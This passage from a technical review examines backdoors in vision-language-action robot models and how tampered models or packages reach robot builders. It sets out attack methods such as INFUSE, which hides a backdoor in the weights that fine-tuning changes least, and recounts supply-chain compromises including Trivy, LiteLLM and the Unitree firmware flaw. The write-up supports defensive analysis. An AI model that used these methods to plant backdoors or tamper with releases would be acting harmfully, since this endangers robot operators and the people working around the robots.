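| MuTRAP | Data or training for the soft prompt | Household (VirtualHome) | UR5e arm on a Segway base |
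| Zhang and colleagues' attack | Altered demonstrations | None | FANUC and xArm arms |

The main scores for BadVLA, GoBA, BackdoorVLA, DropVLA and the 1% attack all come from LIBERO, so they were all measured with its objects, lighting and camera positions. Physical tests are fewer and much smaller, with mixed results. BackdoorVLA completed the attacker's sequence in 50% of trials on a Franka arm with π0-fast, about the same as in simulation.

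Huang and colleagues used two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. In 80 triggered trials, the real robot arm failed its proper task 72 times and completed the attacker's task 46 times (57.5%). The same model, π0.5, averaged 80.3% in simulation. Much of the gap is probably due to the difficulty of the real tasks, because even the untampered model succeeded in only 62.5% of clean trials.

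The most consistent physical results come from Zhang and colleagues, who used commercial industrial arms. They altered five training recordings, 10% of the set, so that the robot would drop a part while lifting it whenever a common workshop object lay at the edge of the scene. The attack worked in 36 of 40 runs with the trigger, and the robots did their task correctly in 37 of 40 runs without it. The model was smaller than a VLA, and each condition had only ten runs. Simulated work had left open whether an industrial controller would reject the malicious movement. In this study it did not, because dropping a screw stays within every limit on speed, torque and position.

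None of these machines had to drive through a building, although MuTRAP's arm stood on a wheeled base. An experiment with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, is closer to an AMR. The loss has the same form for wheels as for arms, except that the actions are a speed and a turning rate instead of joint movements and a gripper command. The biggest difference is the camera view. A LIBERO camera looks at one table, while an AMR passes a floor marker in a few seconds, during which the marker grows, shifts and leaves the frame.

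The evidence is mixed on whether a backdoor still works when its trigger appears in a different part of the image. BadVLA worked almost equally well wherever the trigger appeared, but its attacker had retrained the perception module. DropVLA's attacker could only alter the training data, and the attack succeeded far less often when the trigger moved to a part of the image that the poisoned recordings had not covered.

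## Does a backdoor survive the buyer's own fine-tuning?

Companies that download an open VLA usually fine-tune it on recordings of their own robot doing their own tasks. This changes the weights, including some that a backdoor may need. An attacker who tampers with a base model, a checkpoint that others will train further, doesn't control that later training. If fine-tuning reliably erased backdoors, a poisoned base model would endanger only users who deploy it without fine-tuning. The remaining threats would be attacks during or after the buyer's training, such as poisoned demonstrations in the buyer's dataset, a dishonest training contractor or a tampered update. VicOne's 50-robot scenario doesn't require a backdoor to survive fine-tuning, because the attacker inserts the finished model into an update.

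Fine-tuning on clean data weakens a backdoor only as a side effect, when training for the new task changes weights that the backdoor also uses. The buyer's loss contains only the imitation term for ordinary scenes, and the trigger never appears in the data, so no example corrects the model's response to it. How much the backdoor weakens depends on which weights change and by how much.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

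Zhou, Tie and colleagues tested this for BadVLA by planting the backdoor in a model trained on one LIBERO suite, then retraining the model on each of the other three. Before retraining, the model failed every task in the new suites, with or without the trigger. After retraining, it could do those tasks, and the trigger still worked. Across the twelve combinations of old and new suite, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 71.2% to 100% and averaged about 93%. The averages in the paper range from 90.6% to 97.9%, but each includes the original suite, on which the model was not retrained.

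Even in the case with the lowest ASR, 71.2%, the trigger must have stopped every run in which it appeared. BadVLA's formula lowers the ASR when clean performance is poor, and this model completed only 70.0% of clean runs, against 98.3% for the untampered baseline. Dividing 70.0 by 98.3 gives 71.2%, so poor clean performance accounts for the whole shortfall. The abstract of the published version of *BadVLA* lists "model fine-tuning" among the things the attack withstands.

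Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Inject Once Survive Later*. They planted backdoors in base models using LIBERO-90, a larger set of tasks from the same benchmark, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data from the four usual suites. After fine-tuning, BadVLA's average ASR on OpenVLA was only 31.7%. The model completed 87.1% of tasks without the trigger and 62.2% with it. Fine-tuning had removed most of the backdoor's effect, but a robot that fails an extra quarter of its tasks whenever a certain object is in view would still be a problem.

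### A backdoor in the weights that change least

The same paper introduces an attack designed to last, called INFUSE (injection into fine-tune-insensitive modules). The attacker controls the base model before its release, but never sees the user's data or touches the user's training. The attacker first fine-tunes a clean copy on several tasks and measures how much each module changes. The simplest measure is the average change per weight:

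Dᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) · Σₚ |θ′ᵢₚ − θᵢₚ|

Nᵢ is the number of weights in module i, and θᵢₚ and θ′ᵢₚ are the values of its weight p before and after fine-tuning. A second measure emphasizes changes in weights to which the loss is sensitive. A third compares the module's outputs for the same inputs before and after fine-tuning. INFUSE rescales the three measures and averages them into one score per module, then selects modules, starting with the lowest score, until they account for a set share of the total change.

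When OpenVLA-OFT was fine-tuned, the weights in the vision backbone, the language backbone and the projector between them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those in the action head and the module that feeds in the robot's joint positions. This is partly because developers usually hold the visual encoder nearly fixed to preserve what it learned from web images and to have fewer weights to train, as Li, Yin and colleagues note, while the action head has to fit the particular robot.

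The attacker then freezes the sensitive modules and trains only the stable ones, using a mix of clean and poisoned demonstrations. The trigger is an ordinary object such as a blue mug. When the user later fine-tunes the model, most of the change happens outside the stable modules.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested whether the backdoor's location matters by planting it in different parts of OpenVLA. After clean fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 95.3% with the backdoor in the stable modules, 42.2% with it spread over the whole model, and 10.8% with it in the sensitive modules. This comparison is the best evidence for their explanation.

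### What remained after clean fine-tuning

The paper compares INFUSE with BadVLA on three VLAs, using BadVLA's ASR formula.

| Test after clean fine-tuning | ASR, BadVLA | ASR, INFUSE | Clean success, INFUSE | Clean success, untampered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA in LIBERO | 31.7% | 95.3% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| π0.5 in LIBERO | 45.2% | 85.9% | 90.7% | 96.8% |
| SpatialVLA in SimplerEnv | 39.4% | 91.7% | 40.8% | 42.7% |
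| OpenVLA-OFT on a real Franka arm | 36.6% | 79.8% | 28.3% | 29.3% |

The result on the real arm is weaker than the 79.8% figure makes it seem. The tasks were knocking an object over, covering one with a towel and putting one in a box, and even the untampered model failed about seven times in ten. The trigger reduced success from 28.3% to 5.3% with INFUSE and from 28.0% to 19.0% with BadVLA. The difference between the attacks is still clear, but a robot this unreliable would not be in service, and its user would have trouble telling sabotage from ordinary failure. The same problem affects three of the four SimplerEnv tasks, where the untampered model succeeded less than 30% of the time.

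The scores also measure whether the trigger disrupts the robot's task, not whether the attacker can control the robot. INFUSE trains the model towards actions the attacker chose, but the paper doesn't report how often the robot completed them after the user's fine-tuning. A plot of the arm's path shows that fine-tuning partly corrected the malicious movement, but the arm still deviated enough to spoil the task. Like BadVLA's original scores, INFUSE's scores are weak evidence that a trigger could make an AMR carry out a planned manoeuvre.

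The test also favours the attacker. Zhou, Wei and colleagues found the stable modules by measuring changes during fine-tuning on the four LIBERO suites and on real-robot recordings, and their later tests used much the same kinds of data. A real attacker would have to guess how buyers will fine-tune the model. A rough guess may be enough, since the vision and language modules are likely to change little for many buyers.

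A different group has confirmed the main result. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reproduced INFUSE on OpenVLA in *TrustVLA*, a paper about a runtime defence. After clean fine-tuning, their model completed 488 of 500 runs in the Spatial suite without the trigger and none of 500 with it. In the Object suite, it completed 490 runs without the trigger and none with it.

The two groups' results differ more on how well resetting suspicious modules removes the backdoor. Zhou, Wei and colleagues reset up to 20% of modules and still measured an ASR of 90.4%. Fu and colleagues reset the same share and measured an average ASR of 60.1%, ranging from 20.9% in the Spatial suite to 98.9% in the Goal suite. In Fu and colleagues' version, the defender finds the modules to reset by comparing the model with a clean base checkpoint, but a buyer who has a trustworthy copy of that checkpoint could start from it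 instead.

### Who controls the retraining?

BadVLA assumes a customer who outsources training to the attacker and receives a finished model, while INFUSE assumes one who downloads a base model and trains it alone. Zhou, Wei and colleagues criticise BadVLA for relying on an attacker who can influence the customer's fine-tuning.

Differences in which modules were retrained probably explain much of the conflict. In its normal second stage, BadVLA freezes the visual projector, which contains the backdoor in the OpenVLA experiments, and trains the other modules for 30,000 steps. The paper doesn't state which modules were frozen when the model was retrained on a new suite. If the projector was frozen again, the weights with the backdoor could not change, and the backdoor's survival would be little evidence that it survives when a buyer trains every module.

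The projector, however, is among the modules that INFUSE identifies as stable, so BadVLA's backdoor should have been fairly likely to survive there even when the user did the training. BadVLA's backdoor may be easier to remove because it never trains the model to produce a wrong action. A small change to the projector, together with larger changes downstream, might therefore be enough to make the features of triggered scenes usable again. INFUSE trains the vision and language modules together to produce wrong actions, which may make the link between trigger and action harder to remove. Retraining BadVLA's model twice, once with the projector frozen and once without, would show how much freezing it affects the backdoor's survival.

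The 31.7% figure also comes from a rival team's version of BadVLA. Fu and colleagues reproduced both attacks but report results after clean fine-tuning only for INFUSE, so they don't settle the dispute.

*BadVLA* is therefore poor support for the common claim that VLA backdoors survive fine-tuning in general. Its test shows that a backdoor survives when a model moves from one LIBERO suite to another, under a procedure the attackers ran and only partly described. INFUSE is much better evidence for the threat from a poisoned base model, because the attacker has no part in the later training.

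### Longer retraining and different robots

Zhou, Wei and colleagues describe INFUSE as effective after "arbitrary" fine-tuning, but they don't state how long the user's training lasted. Huang and colleagues do give step counts for their attack with 1% poisoned data. They retrained the backdoored OpenVLA-OFT on clean data from the Spatial suite:

| Clean retraining | Attacker's task completed, with trigger | Proper task completed, no trigger |
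|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| 5,000 steps | 73.4% | 90.2% |

Most of the drop came in the first 1,000 steps. Huang and colleagues point out that some of it probably reflects a general decline in skill, because performance on the proper task fell too. These results are the best evidence that an attacker can still control the robot, not just disrupt it, after some retraining.

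This is a mild test, however, because the retraining lasted only 5,000 steps, a sixth of the length of BadVLA's second stage, and used tasks the model had already learned. Fine-tuning changes the weights little when the model already fits the data. A buyer who teaches a robot new tasks in a new building would probably change the weights more.

*ATAAT* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. If an attacker puts the backdoor in parameters that normal tasks hardly use, training on new clean data will change those parameters only slightly. The reasoning is similar to INFUSE's, but it assumes that the buyer's tasks will also hardly use those parameters.

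Tests on different robot bodies are also limited, and none of these studies used a wheeled robot. The closest is the SpatialVLA experiment, in which the user fine-tuned the model on Bridge, a separate collection of robot recordings, and ran it on a simulated WidowX arm. The INFUSE backdoor persisted, but both the old and the new tasks involved an arm at a table. A buyer who adapted such a model to an AMR would have to replace the action head or retrain it heavily to drive wheels. INFUSE might still make the vision and language modules react to the trigger, but a malicious arm movement has no obvious equivalent on wheels, so erratic driving seems more likely than a manoeuvre the attacker had planned.

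Attack success can vary greatly even before the buyer retrains the model. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) reproduced BadVLA on SmolVLA, a model with 450 million weights, using recordings from a small SO-100 arm. The attack success rate was 82% on a pick-and-place dataset and 38% on a cube-sorting dataset. Both rates come from 100 held-out frames per dataset, not complete runs, so they aren't comparable with those from LIBERO. The results still show that BadVLA's near-perfect scores on OpenVLA don't carry over to every model and task.

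### Does shrinking the model remove the backdoor?

A robot's onboard computer is limited, so a builder may compress a VLA before installing it. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights or whole groups of them. *RLRC* (2025) reports that quantising OpenVLA's language backbone had minimal effect on its performance in LIBERO. A backdoor may well survive such a small change too, but the experiment measured only normal performance.

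Heavy pruning is a more drastic change. *SPAR* (2026) cut the language backbone of π0.5 from 2.34 billion weights to 0.09 billion, then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to raise average success in LIBERO back to 93.45%. Without this recovery training, the model may fail almost every task. In *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026), removing 63% of the effective weights in OpenVLA-OFT's language backbone reduced success in the Long suite from 93.2% to 0.8%.

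INFUSE puts part of its backdoor in that backbone, so pruning on this scale could destroy the backdoor, although the vision modules might still carry enough of it to work. The recovery method in the distillation paper also trains the pruned model to reproduce the original's internal representations, which could help any backdoor in the original survive. Neither pruning paper set out to study whether backdoors survive pruning.

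Fine-pruning, a defence that removes units with little role in normal behaviour and then retrains the model, provides some direct evidence. Guo and colleagues report that their backdoor, which responds to the arm's starting pose, still works after fine-pruning. When Fu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to INFUSE, the model failed with the trigger, but it also failed all 500 clean runs in the Spatial suite, so the result doesn't show whether the backdoor survived.

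The compression tests in the BadVLA and INFUSE papers apply JPEG compression to the camera images. At 20% image quality, BadVLA's average ASR was 97.7% and INFUSE's was 87.5%, so blurring fine detail doesn't hide the trigger. These tests don't show whether a backdoor survives compression of the model's weights.

Compression can even help activate a backdoor. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language models that discard the less important parts of an image to save computing time. The backdoor depends on both the trigger and this reduced input, so an inspector who tests the model with full images can miss it. The paper does not cover robots, but a builder who uses the same shortcut in a VLA would need to test the model with that shortcut on.

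## How can a tampered model or package reach the people who build the robot?

INFUSE and FlowHijack both need a developer to download the attacker's checkpoint and build on it. Robot developers routinely build on downloaded checkpoints. They also take much of their other software and data from public sites, and an attacker can tamper with any of it. Many of these downloads are ordinary code, so an attacker can use them without knowing machine learning.

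### What does a robot developer download?

One example is LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source library for robot learning. According to *LeRobot*, the paper that presents it, the library covers everything from motor control to storing and streaming datasets. Hugging Face also runs the Hub, a site where people publish models and datasets.

Robot developers download models, data and software made by others, and they trust a different party for each kind of download. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), the announcement of the July release, describes ready-made VLA checkpoints, including a base model for fine-tuning, and more than 100,000 recordings of two-armed tasks. Each new simulation benchmark in the release also has a container image, which bundles a program with the libraries and settings it needs.

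| Download | What the developer takes on trust | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Every contributor's recordings and labels | The developer, by watching the recordings |
| Checkpoints and adapters | The publisher's data and training run | The publisher; scanners look only for hidden code |
| Robot-learning libraries | The maintainers' code and all the packages it needs | The maintainers |
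| Plugins and ROS packages | The code of one outside author or team | Often only that author or team |
| Container images | Whoever built the image, and everything inside it | The builder, or a user who unpacks it |
| Build tools | That today's copy does the same as yesterday's | The tool's maker |

Outside authors can publish a new LeRobot policy as a plugin without submitting it to the LeRobot team for review. They can do the same for robots, cameras and simulated environments. Anyone who installs such a plugin runs its author's code.

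The example commands in the announcement identify a checkpoint by its publisher and name, with no version. A developer who copies them gets whatever file is in the publisher's account that day. If someone steals the account's password and replaces the file, the same commands will download the replacement.

### Files that run code and weights that misbehave

Machine-learning software has long saved models with pickle, a Python format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can call other functions on the computer. Anyone who opens a malicious pickle file therefore runs the attacker's code, even if they never use the model. Hugging Face created a safer format, Safetensors, which stores arrays of numbers and a description of their shapes, and contains no code to execute.

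A backdoored checkpoint contains no such code. Its weights are valid numbers in a valid file, and they do harm only when the robot uses them to choose an action. A company can scan pickle files for dangerous calls or refuse the format altogether, but neither measure stops a backdoor in the weights, because no single number among several billion is wrong. An INFUSE model saved in Safetensors would pass both checks.

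Malicious code can also lead to malicious weights. Code that runs when a developer opens a file could alter other models on the same computer, or steal the credentials the developer uses to publish them. This could give an attacker the control over training or release that many of the backdoors above require.

The clearest disclosed case of a checkpoint that runs code involves NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building language and speech models. According to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), a flaw in how NeMo read checkpoints let an attacker run code if the victim opened a malicious file. NVIDIA has issued a fix. Robot developers load checkpoints in much the same way as NeMo does, although NeMo is not a robot framework.

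### Disclosed flaws in robot-learning frameworks

LeRobot has a related flaw, but the dangerous data arrives over the network rather than in a downloaded checkpoint. A robot with a weak onboard computer can send its observations to a policy server, a stronger machine that runs the model and returns actions. LeRobot versions through 0.5.1 unpack this traffic with pickle, without authentication or encryption, according to *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). An attacker who can reach the server or the robot's client over the network can run code on that machine.

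The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a researcher known as "chenpinji" told the LeRobot team about it in December 2025. The team acknowledged the risk in January and replied that this part of the code needed an almost complete rewrite. Valentin Lobstein of the security firm VulnCheck found the flaw independently and published details in April, when there was still no patch. Lobstein noted that the code contained comments that silenced the security tool's warnings about these calls. Steven Palma, the project's tech lead, said LeRobot had so far been mainly a research and prototyping tool, so the security of deployed systems had not been a strong focus.

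The team planned the fix for version 0.6.0, but the announcement of that version doesn't mention it. Nine days after the release, OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), a record in another public database, still listed the affected versions as "through 0.5.1", which is consistent with a successful fix but doesn't confirm one. The announcement also advises anyone who needs GR00T N1.5, an older NVIDIA model, to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1, the last version listed as affected.

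NVIDIA's own code for GR00T had a similar weakness. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.8, because an attacker needs no login and can run code as root, which gives full control of the machine. The Zero Day Initiative had published an earlier advisory with the same title in August 2025, and NVIDIA received the report of this second flaw the next day, which suggests its first repair was incomplete. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's software for training robots in simulation, had a critical flaw of the same kind in versions before 2.3.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33210* (2025).

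These records show that several robot frameworks unpacked data from outside without checking it, but none lists a malicious checkpoint as the attack route. It would take a further test to show that a malicious model on a hub could take over a robot builder's computer through one of these frameworks.

### How much ROS software comes from outside?

Many AMR developers work mainly with ROS 2 and may never use a VLA. They combine the ROS 2 core with packages and container images for their sensors, motors and maps. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) counted 4,429 ROS-related images on Docker and 5,322 repositories on GitHub.

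The images had 74.7 million pulls, or downloads, in total. About thirty images from the main verified publishers, such as ros, osrf and moveit, accounted for 89.8% of them. About 4,400 images from other publishers had the remaining 7.6 million pulls (10.2%), an average of about 1,700 each. The repositories belonged to 3,636 owners. Only 76 were marked official, and more than 2,000 had fewer than five stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

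These figures show that an attacker's plausible ROS image would be one of many unofficial images, and that users regularly install images from publishers they have little means of judging. The figures measure exposure, and Shen and colleagues state that they don't imply any malicious content. The number of pulls also doesn't equal the number of robots, because an automated build may fetch the same image many times a day. An unofficial image may also be sound work by a university laboratory.

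### Packages that get round ROS 2 security

SROS 2, the optional security features of ROS 2, authenticates the programs on a robot and encrypts their messages. This protection depends on the surrounding software not having been tampered with. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019) described how an adversary who had placed an altered copy of OpenSSL, the encryption library that SROS 2 depends on, could steal data from a sensor. ROS 2's security did not keep checking that its libraries were unaltered.

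In 2025, Sakib, Martinez and colleagues demonstrated a trojaned SROS 2 package, meaning one with hidden malicious code, on an autonomous platform. A developer might install such a package to make the robot safer. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) reports that the package stole credentials from the keystore, the folder that holds the robot's keys and certificates. With these legitimate credentials, the attacker could impersonate the robot's programs without breaking the encryption.

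Shen and colleagues' own attack doesn't need the credentials. They assume that the victim has already installed a compromised package or container, which runs with an ordinary user's privileges. The malicious code intercepts messages inside the robot's software before SROS 2 protects them, and can change both the commands to the robot and its reports about what it is doing. SROS 2 then authenticates and encrypts the false messages as usual.

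The attack was tested on a Franka arm doing a pick-and-place task, in 100 runs with SROS 2 and 100 without. In every run, the arm made unauthorised movements while the operator's display showed the normal task. The false reports also passed four automatic detectors, which looked for signs such as impossible speeds and unnatural vibration, in 87% to 100% of runs. The test assumed that no independent sensor was monitoring the arm. On an AMR, a comparable attack might send the fleet server false reports that the robot was waiting at the dock while it drove somewhere else.

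In this test, the researchers installed the malicious code on their own machine, so they did not test whether a developer would choose their package from a public site or whether a reviewer would notice it. The TeamPCP campaign is better evidence on those questions, though it did not target robots.

### The TeamPCP campaign of March 2026

Trivy is an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it in a build pipeline, an automated series of steps that tests and packages their code. The pipeline often holds the credentials for publishing the package, so a tampered scanner can steal them.

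Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the incident report by Trivy's maker, gives the sequence:

- In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub and took a privileged access token.
- On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the incident and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, and the attackers kept their access.
- On 19 March, they redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, the component that runs the scanner in a pipeline, to malicious code. They also published a malicious release of Trivy itself. The team contained the attack after about three hours.
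- On 22 March, the attackers returned and published two more malicious images on Docker Hub.

A version tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and its owner can move it. Pipelines that had used the same version tag for years therefore received the attackers' code without any change to their settings. The code stole passwords, keys and tokens, then ran the normal scan, so developers saw the result they expected. The malware carried the name "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", after a known criminal group. Aqua Security considers the group's involvement plausible but notes that the name could be a false flag. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) traces the whole series of attacks to a single credential that nobody had revoked.

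The attack then spread to other tools. Aqua Security's report mentions a parallel compromise of the GitHub Action for KICS, a scanner made by Checkmarx. Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) found that a few Apache projects used the Trivy Action in their build process.

The best-documented later victim is LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs a common way to call language models from different providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they bypassed the official release process and left the source code on GitHub untouched. LiteLLM believes the compromise came through Trivy, which it used in its build pipeline. FutureSearch, which describes the attack in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), was the first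 to alert PyPI. The packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC that day, according to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026).

Even 40 minutes can matter when pipelines download packages automatically. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK later estimated that the LiteLLM attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. These figures are based on exposure, not confirmed thefts, and CloudSEK says they need independent verification.

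In October, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) attributes this to a leaked master key that the company had not revoked. Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve malicious packages on both PyPI and Docker. In *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found that the malicious code used a feature that runs when Python starts, so it took effect even if the victim didn't use LiteLLM.

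### Did any of this reach a robot?

Neither Aqua Security nor LiteLLM reports any effect on a robot. CloudSEK's list of potentially affected organisations includes NVIDIA, which publishes GR00T and Isaac Lab, but being listed doesn't mean anyone altered its robot software. The trojaned SROS 2 package and Shen and colleagues' malicious code reached robots in researchers' own tests.

This is weak evidence that robots are safe from such attacks, because the makers of a scanner or a Python library wouldn't necessarily learn what an attacker later did with a robot company's stolen password. Still, the attack would take several more steps. The robot company would have to run the bad version in a pipeline that held useful credentials. The attacker would then have to recognise their value, use them to publish a tampered model or package before the company replaced them, and get it past the company's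 tests. TeamPCP's code collected cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, which thieves can turn into money with much less effort.

A robot could also be attacked directly, without a backdoored model. If its planner calls a language model through LiteLLM, the library may be installed on the fleet server or on the robot itself, where a malicious version could steal credentials or run further code.

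### Hashes, signatures and what they prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, which LiteLLM uses, gives 256 bits, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the result. Pinning means recording the hash of a trusted version and refusing anything else. Pipelines that had pinned the Trivy Action to the hash of its code kept running the old code when the attackers moved the tags. Aqua Security calls pinning to a hash the only reliable protection. GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the redirected tags, so a developer who relied on the badge would have thought the tags were safe.

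Pinning also protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image in March, because the image fixed the versions of its dependencies. The same method works for checkpoints and datasets. However, pinning preserves whatever the developer first accepted, even if the file was already bad. It can also keep a known flaw in place, as it would for anyone who pins LeRobot to 0.5.1.

A signature also identifies the publisher. The publisher computes s = Sign(k, H(file)) with a private key k, and anyone can check s against the file with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone who had the private key signed exactly this file. An attacker who breaks into a publisher's account on a model hub can replace a checkpoint, but can't produce a valid signature for the replacement without the key. Robot makers use the same principle when they sign firmware.

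After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images. In October, the attackers could push and approve releases themselves. If a release system signs everything it builds, an attacker who controls it gets a valid signature on malicious software. The signing key therefore needs protection separate from the accounts that approve releases.

A more basic limit for models is that a signature provides no evidence that the training was clean. The signature depends only on the file and the key, so the FlowHijack attacker can truthfully sign a backdoored model, and so can an honest company that trained on demonstrations somebody else had poisoned. Signing does prove who released the model, which makes the publisher easier to hold responsible.

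### Lists of parts and repeatable builds

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, with their versions and preferably their hashes. On 24 March, a company with such a list could have searched it for the two bad LiteLLM versions. The list is especially useful for finding packages that nobody chose directly, and LiteLLM warned that other tools could have installed the bad versions as dependencies. But a list of the robot's components may leave out a scanner like Trivy, which runs only while developers build the software, so the build tools need a separate list.

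For a learned model, the list would have to include the base checkpoint, the adapters and every dataset used for fine-tuning. The list wouldn't reveal a backdoor, but if someone later found one in the base model, the maker could identify which robots ran models derived from it.

Reproducible builds provide a stronger check, in which independent parties build the same source code and should get identical files. If the files differ, either somebody changed one copy or the build process isn't fully repeatable. After the attack, LiteLLM made a simpler comparison, checking its earlier releases against the source code on GitHub. Comparing a release with its source can expose the March packages, because the attackers had changed only the published copies, but it can't expose malicious code already in the source.

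Training is much harder to repeat exactly than a software build. The order of the data, random starting values and small differences in how processors round numbers can all change the weights. Few buyers could afford to retrain a large VLA, though they might manage a small adapter. Even a perfect repetition would only confirm that the published data and code produce the published weights. If one or two of the recordings are poisoned, as in DropVLA, retraining would reproduce the backdoor too.

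## Can a robot's update channel deliver a tampered model?

An over-the-air (OTA) update can replace the model weights on robots already at work, along with the rest of their software, so an attacker who controls the updates could put a backdoor on a whole fleet with one release. VicOne's 50-robot scenario works this way.

### From the build server to the robot

A build server combines compiled code, settings and model files into one release package. A signing system, ideally a separate machine, signs the package with the maker's private key, and the maker uploads it to an update server. If an attacker swaps the model on the build server, the maker will sign and distribute the tampered file as its own. An attacker who breaks into only the update server can withhold the package or offer a different one, but can't produce a valid signature for the substitute.

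Some robots download update packages themselves, while others, such as the four-legged inspection robot Spot, get them from their owner. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), the customer's administrator uploads the release file to the robot and chooses when to install it. Boston Dynamics concludes that the usual concerns about over-the-air services don't apply. That conclusion is fair for delivery, but an attacker with access to the build server could still tamper with the release before the administrator gets it.

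The robot checks the signature over the complete file with a public key the maker stored on it, and installs the release only if the check succeeds. Spot backs up its settings first, and if the installation is interrupted, it returns to the last release that worked. An attacker may also want to return a robot to an earlier version to exploit a flaw the maker has since fixed. MITRE's *MID-026*, a guide to secure firmware updates, treats protection against such rollbacks as optional because it can complicate the device's processes. The guide also warns that someone who can start an update at any time can make a device unavailable. An AMR, for example, could restart in the middle of an aisle.

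Spot keeps checking its software after installation. Each time it starts, secure boot verifies the signature on each piece of software before running it. When Spot later reads program files from disk, it compares them with a hash tree, which combines the hashes of small blocks into one top hash that the maker has signed. Spot can therefore check one block without reading the others.

Warehouse robots reportedly have similar protection. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Security* (2025) states that updates for Stretch, its box-moving robot, are signed and encrypted, and that owners control when to install them. Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), an AMR maker, added code signing in 2022, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *MiR Introduces New Software for Smoother, Smarter and Faster Performance* (2022). Both accounts come from the manufacturers, and signing protects a robot only if it refuses to install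 unsigned updates. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (2018) reports Cerrudo and Apa's finding that SoftBank's humanoid robots Nao and Pepper would install unsigned firmware because an attacker could skip the signature check.

### Hiding an update and proving its origin

Encryption hides an update's contents, while a signature proves who released it. The two are easy to confuse because both use keys and make a file look protected.

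With symmetric encryption, the maker encrypts a package m as c = Enc(k, m), and the robot decrypts it with the same key, m = Dec(k, c), so every robot must store k or be able to derive it. Anyone who extracts k from one robot can read the maker's packages and can also encrypt an altered package m′ as c′ = Enc(k, m′). The robot will decrypt c′ without error, so successful decryption does not show who made the package.

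When the maker signs its updates, the robot holds only the maker's public key. Someone who takes a robot apart and copies that key can check signatures but can't create them. A key stored on every robot can help keep an update secret, but it should therefore never be enough to authorise one.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of Unitree's G1 humanoid, found that the same fixed key encrypted the configuration files of several units, so extracting it from one robot exposes the files of the others. The encryption also did not guarantee that a file was authentic. Sabouri contrasts the fleet-wide credentials found on Unitree robots with the cryptographic keys on Spot, which are unique to each robot.

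Spot's per-device keys protect the data on its disk. Boston Dynamics signs release files with one key and encrypts them with another. Someone who extracted the encryption key could study the release, but the robots would still reject an altered copy. Makers of robots with learned models have an extra reason to encrypt, since the weights are expensive to train and some attacks require a copy of them.

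### What does CVE-2026-1442 allow?

Unitree relied on encryption rather than signatures to protect its robots' firmware packages. The researcher Andreas Makris found that an outsider can obtain everything needed to decrypt, change and re-encrypt them. The hacker group AHA! (Austin Hackers Anonymous) disclosed the flaw in late February 2026. In *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the group explains that the robot can't tell whether a package comes from Unitree or an attacker, and suggests signature verification as a defence.

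An attacker could use such a package to overwrite the robot's entire operating system, including any model stored there. AHA! lists several possible results, including a permanently broken robot and ordinary malicious software that acts as a backdoor and survives later updates. The group doesn't report putting a poisoned model into a package, although the format wouldn't prevent it.

NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* describes the flaw as apparently affecting all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026. It lists seven models, all versions of the four-legged Go1 and Go2 robots. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) lists the package format itself as the affected product, in versions up to that date. The flaw is therefore evidence only about Unitree's robots, and neither record mentions a warehouse AMR.

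The flaw's severity score is 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high. The attack is simple and requires no account on the robot, but the attacker needs local access and a user has to take some action. The LeRobot and GR00T flaws, which an attacker can exploit over the network, both scored above 9.

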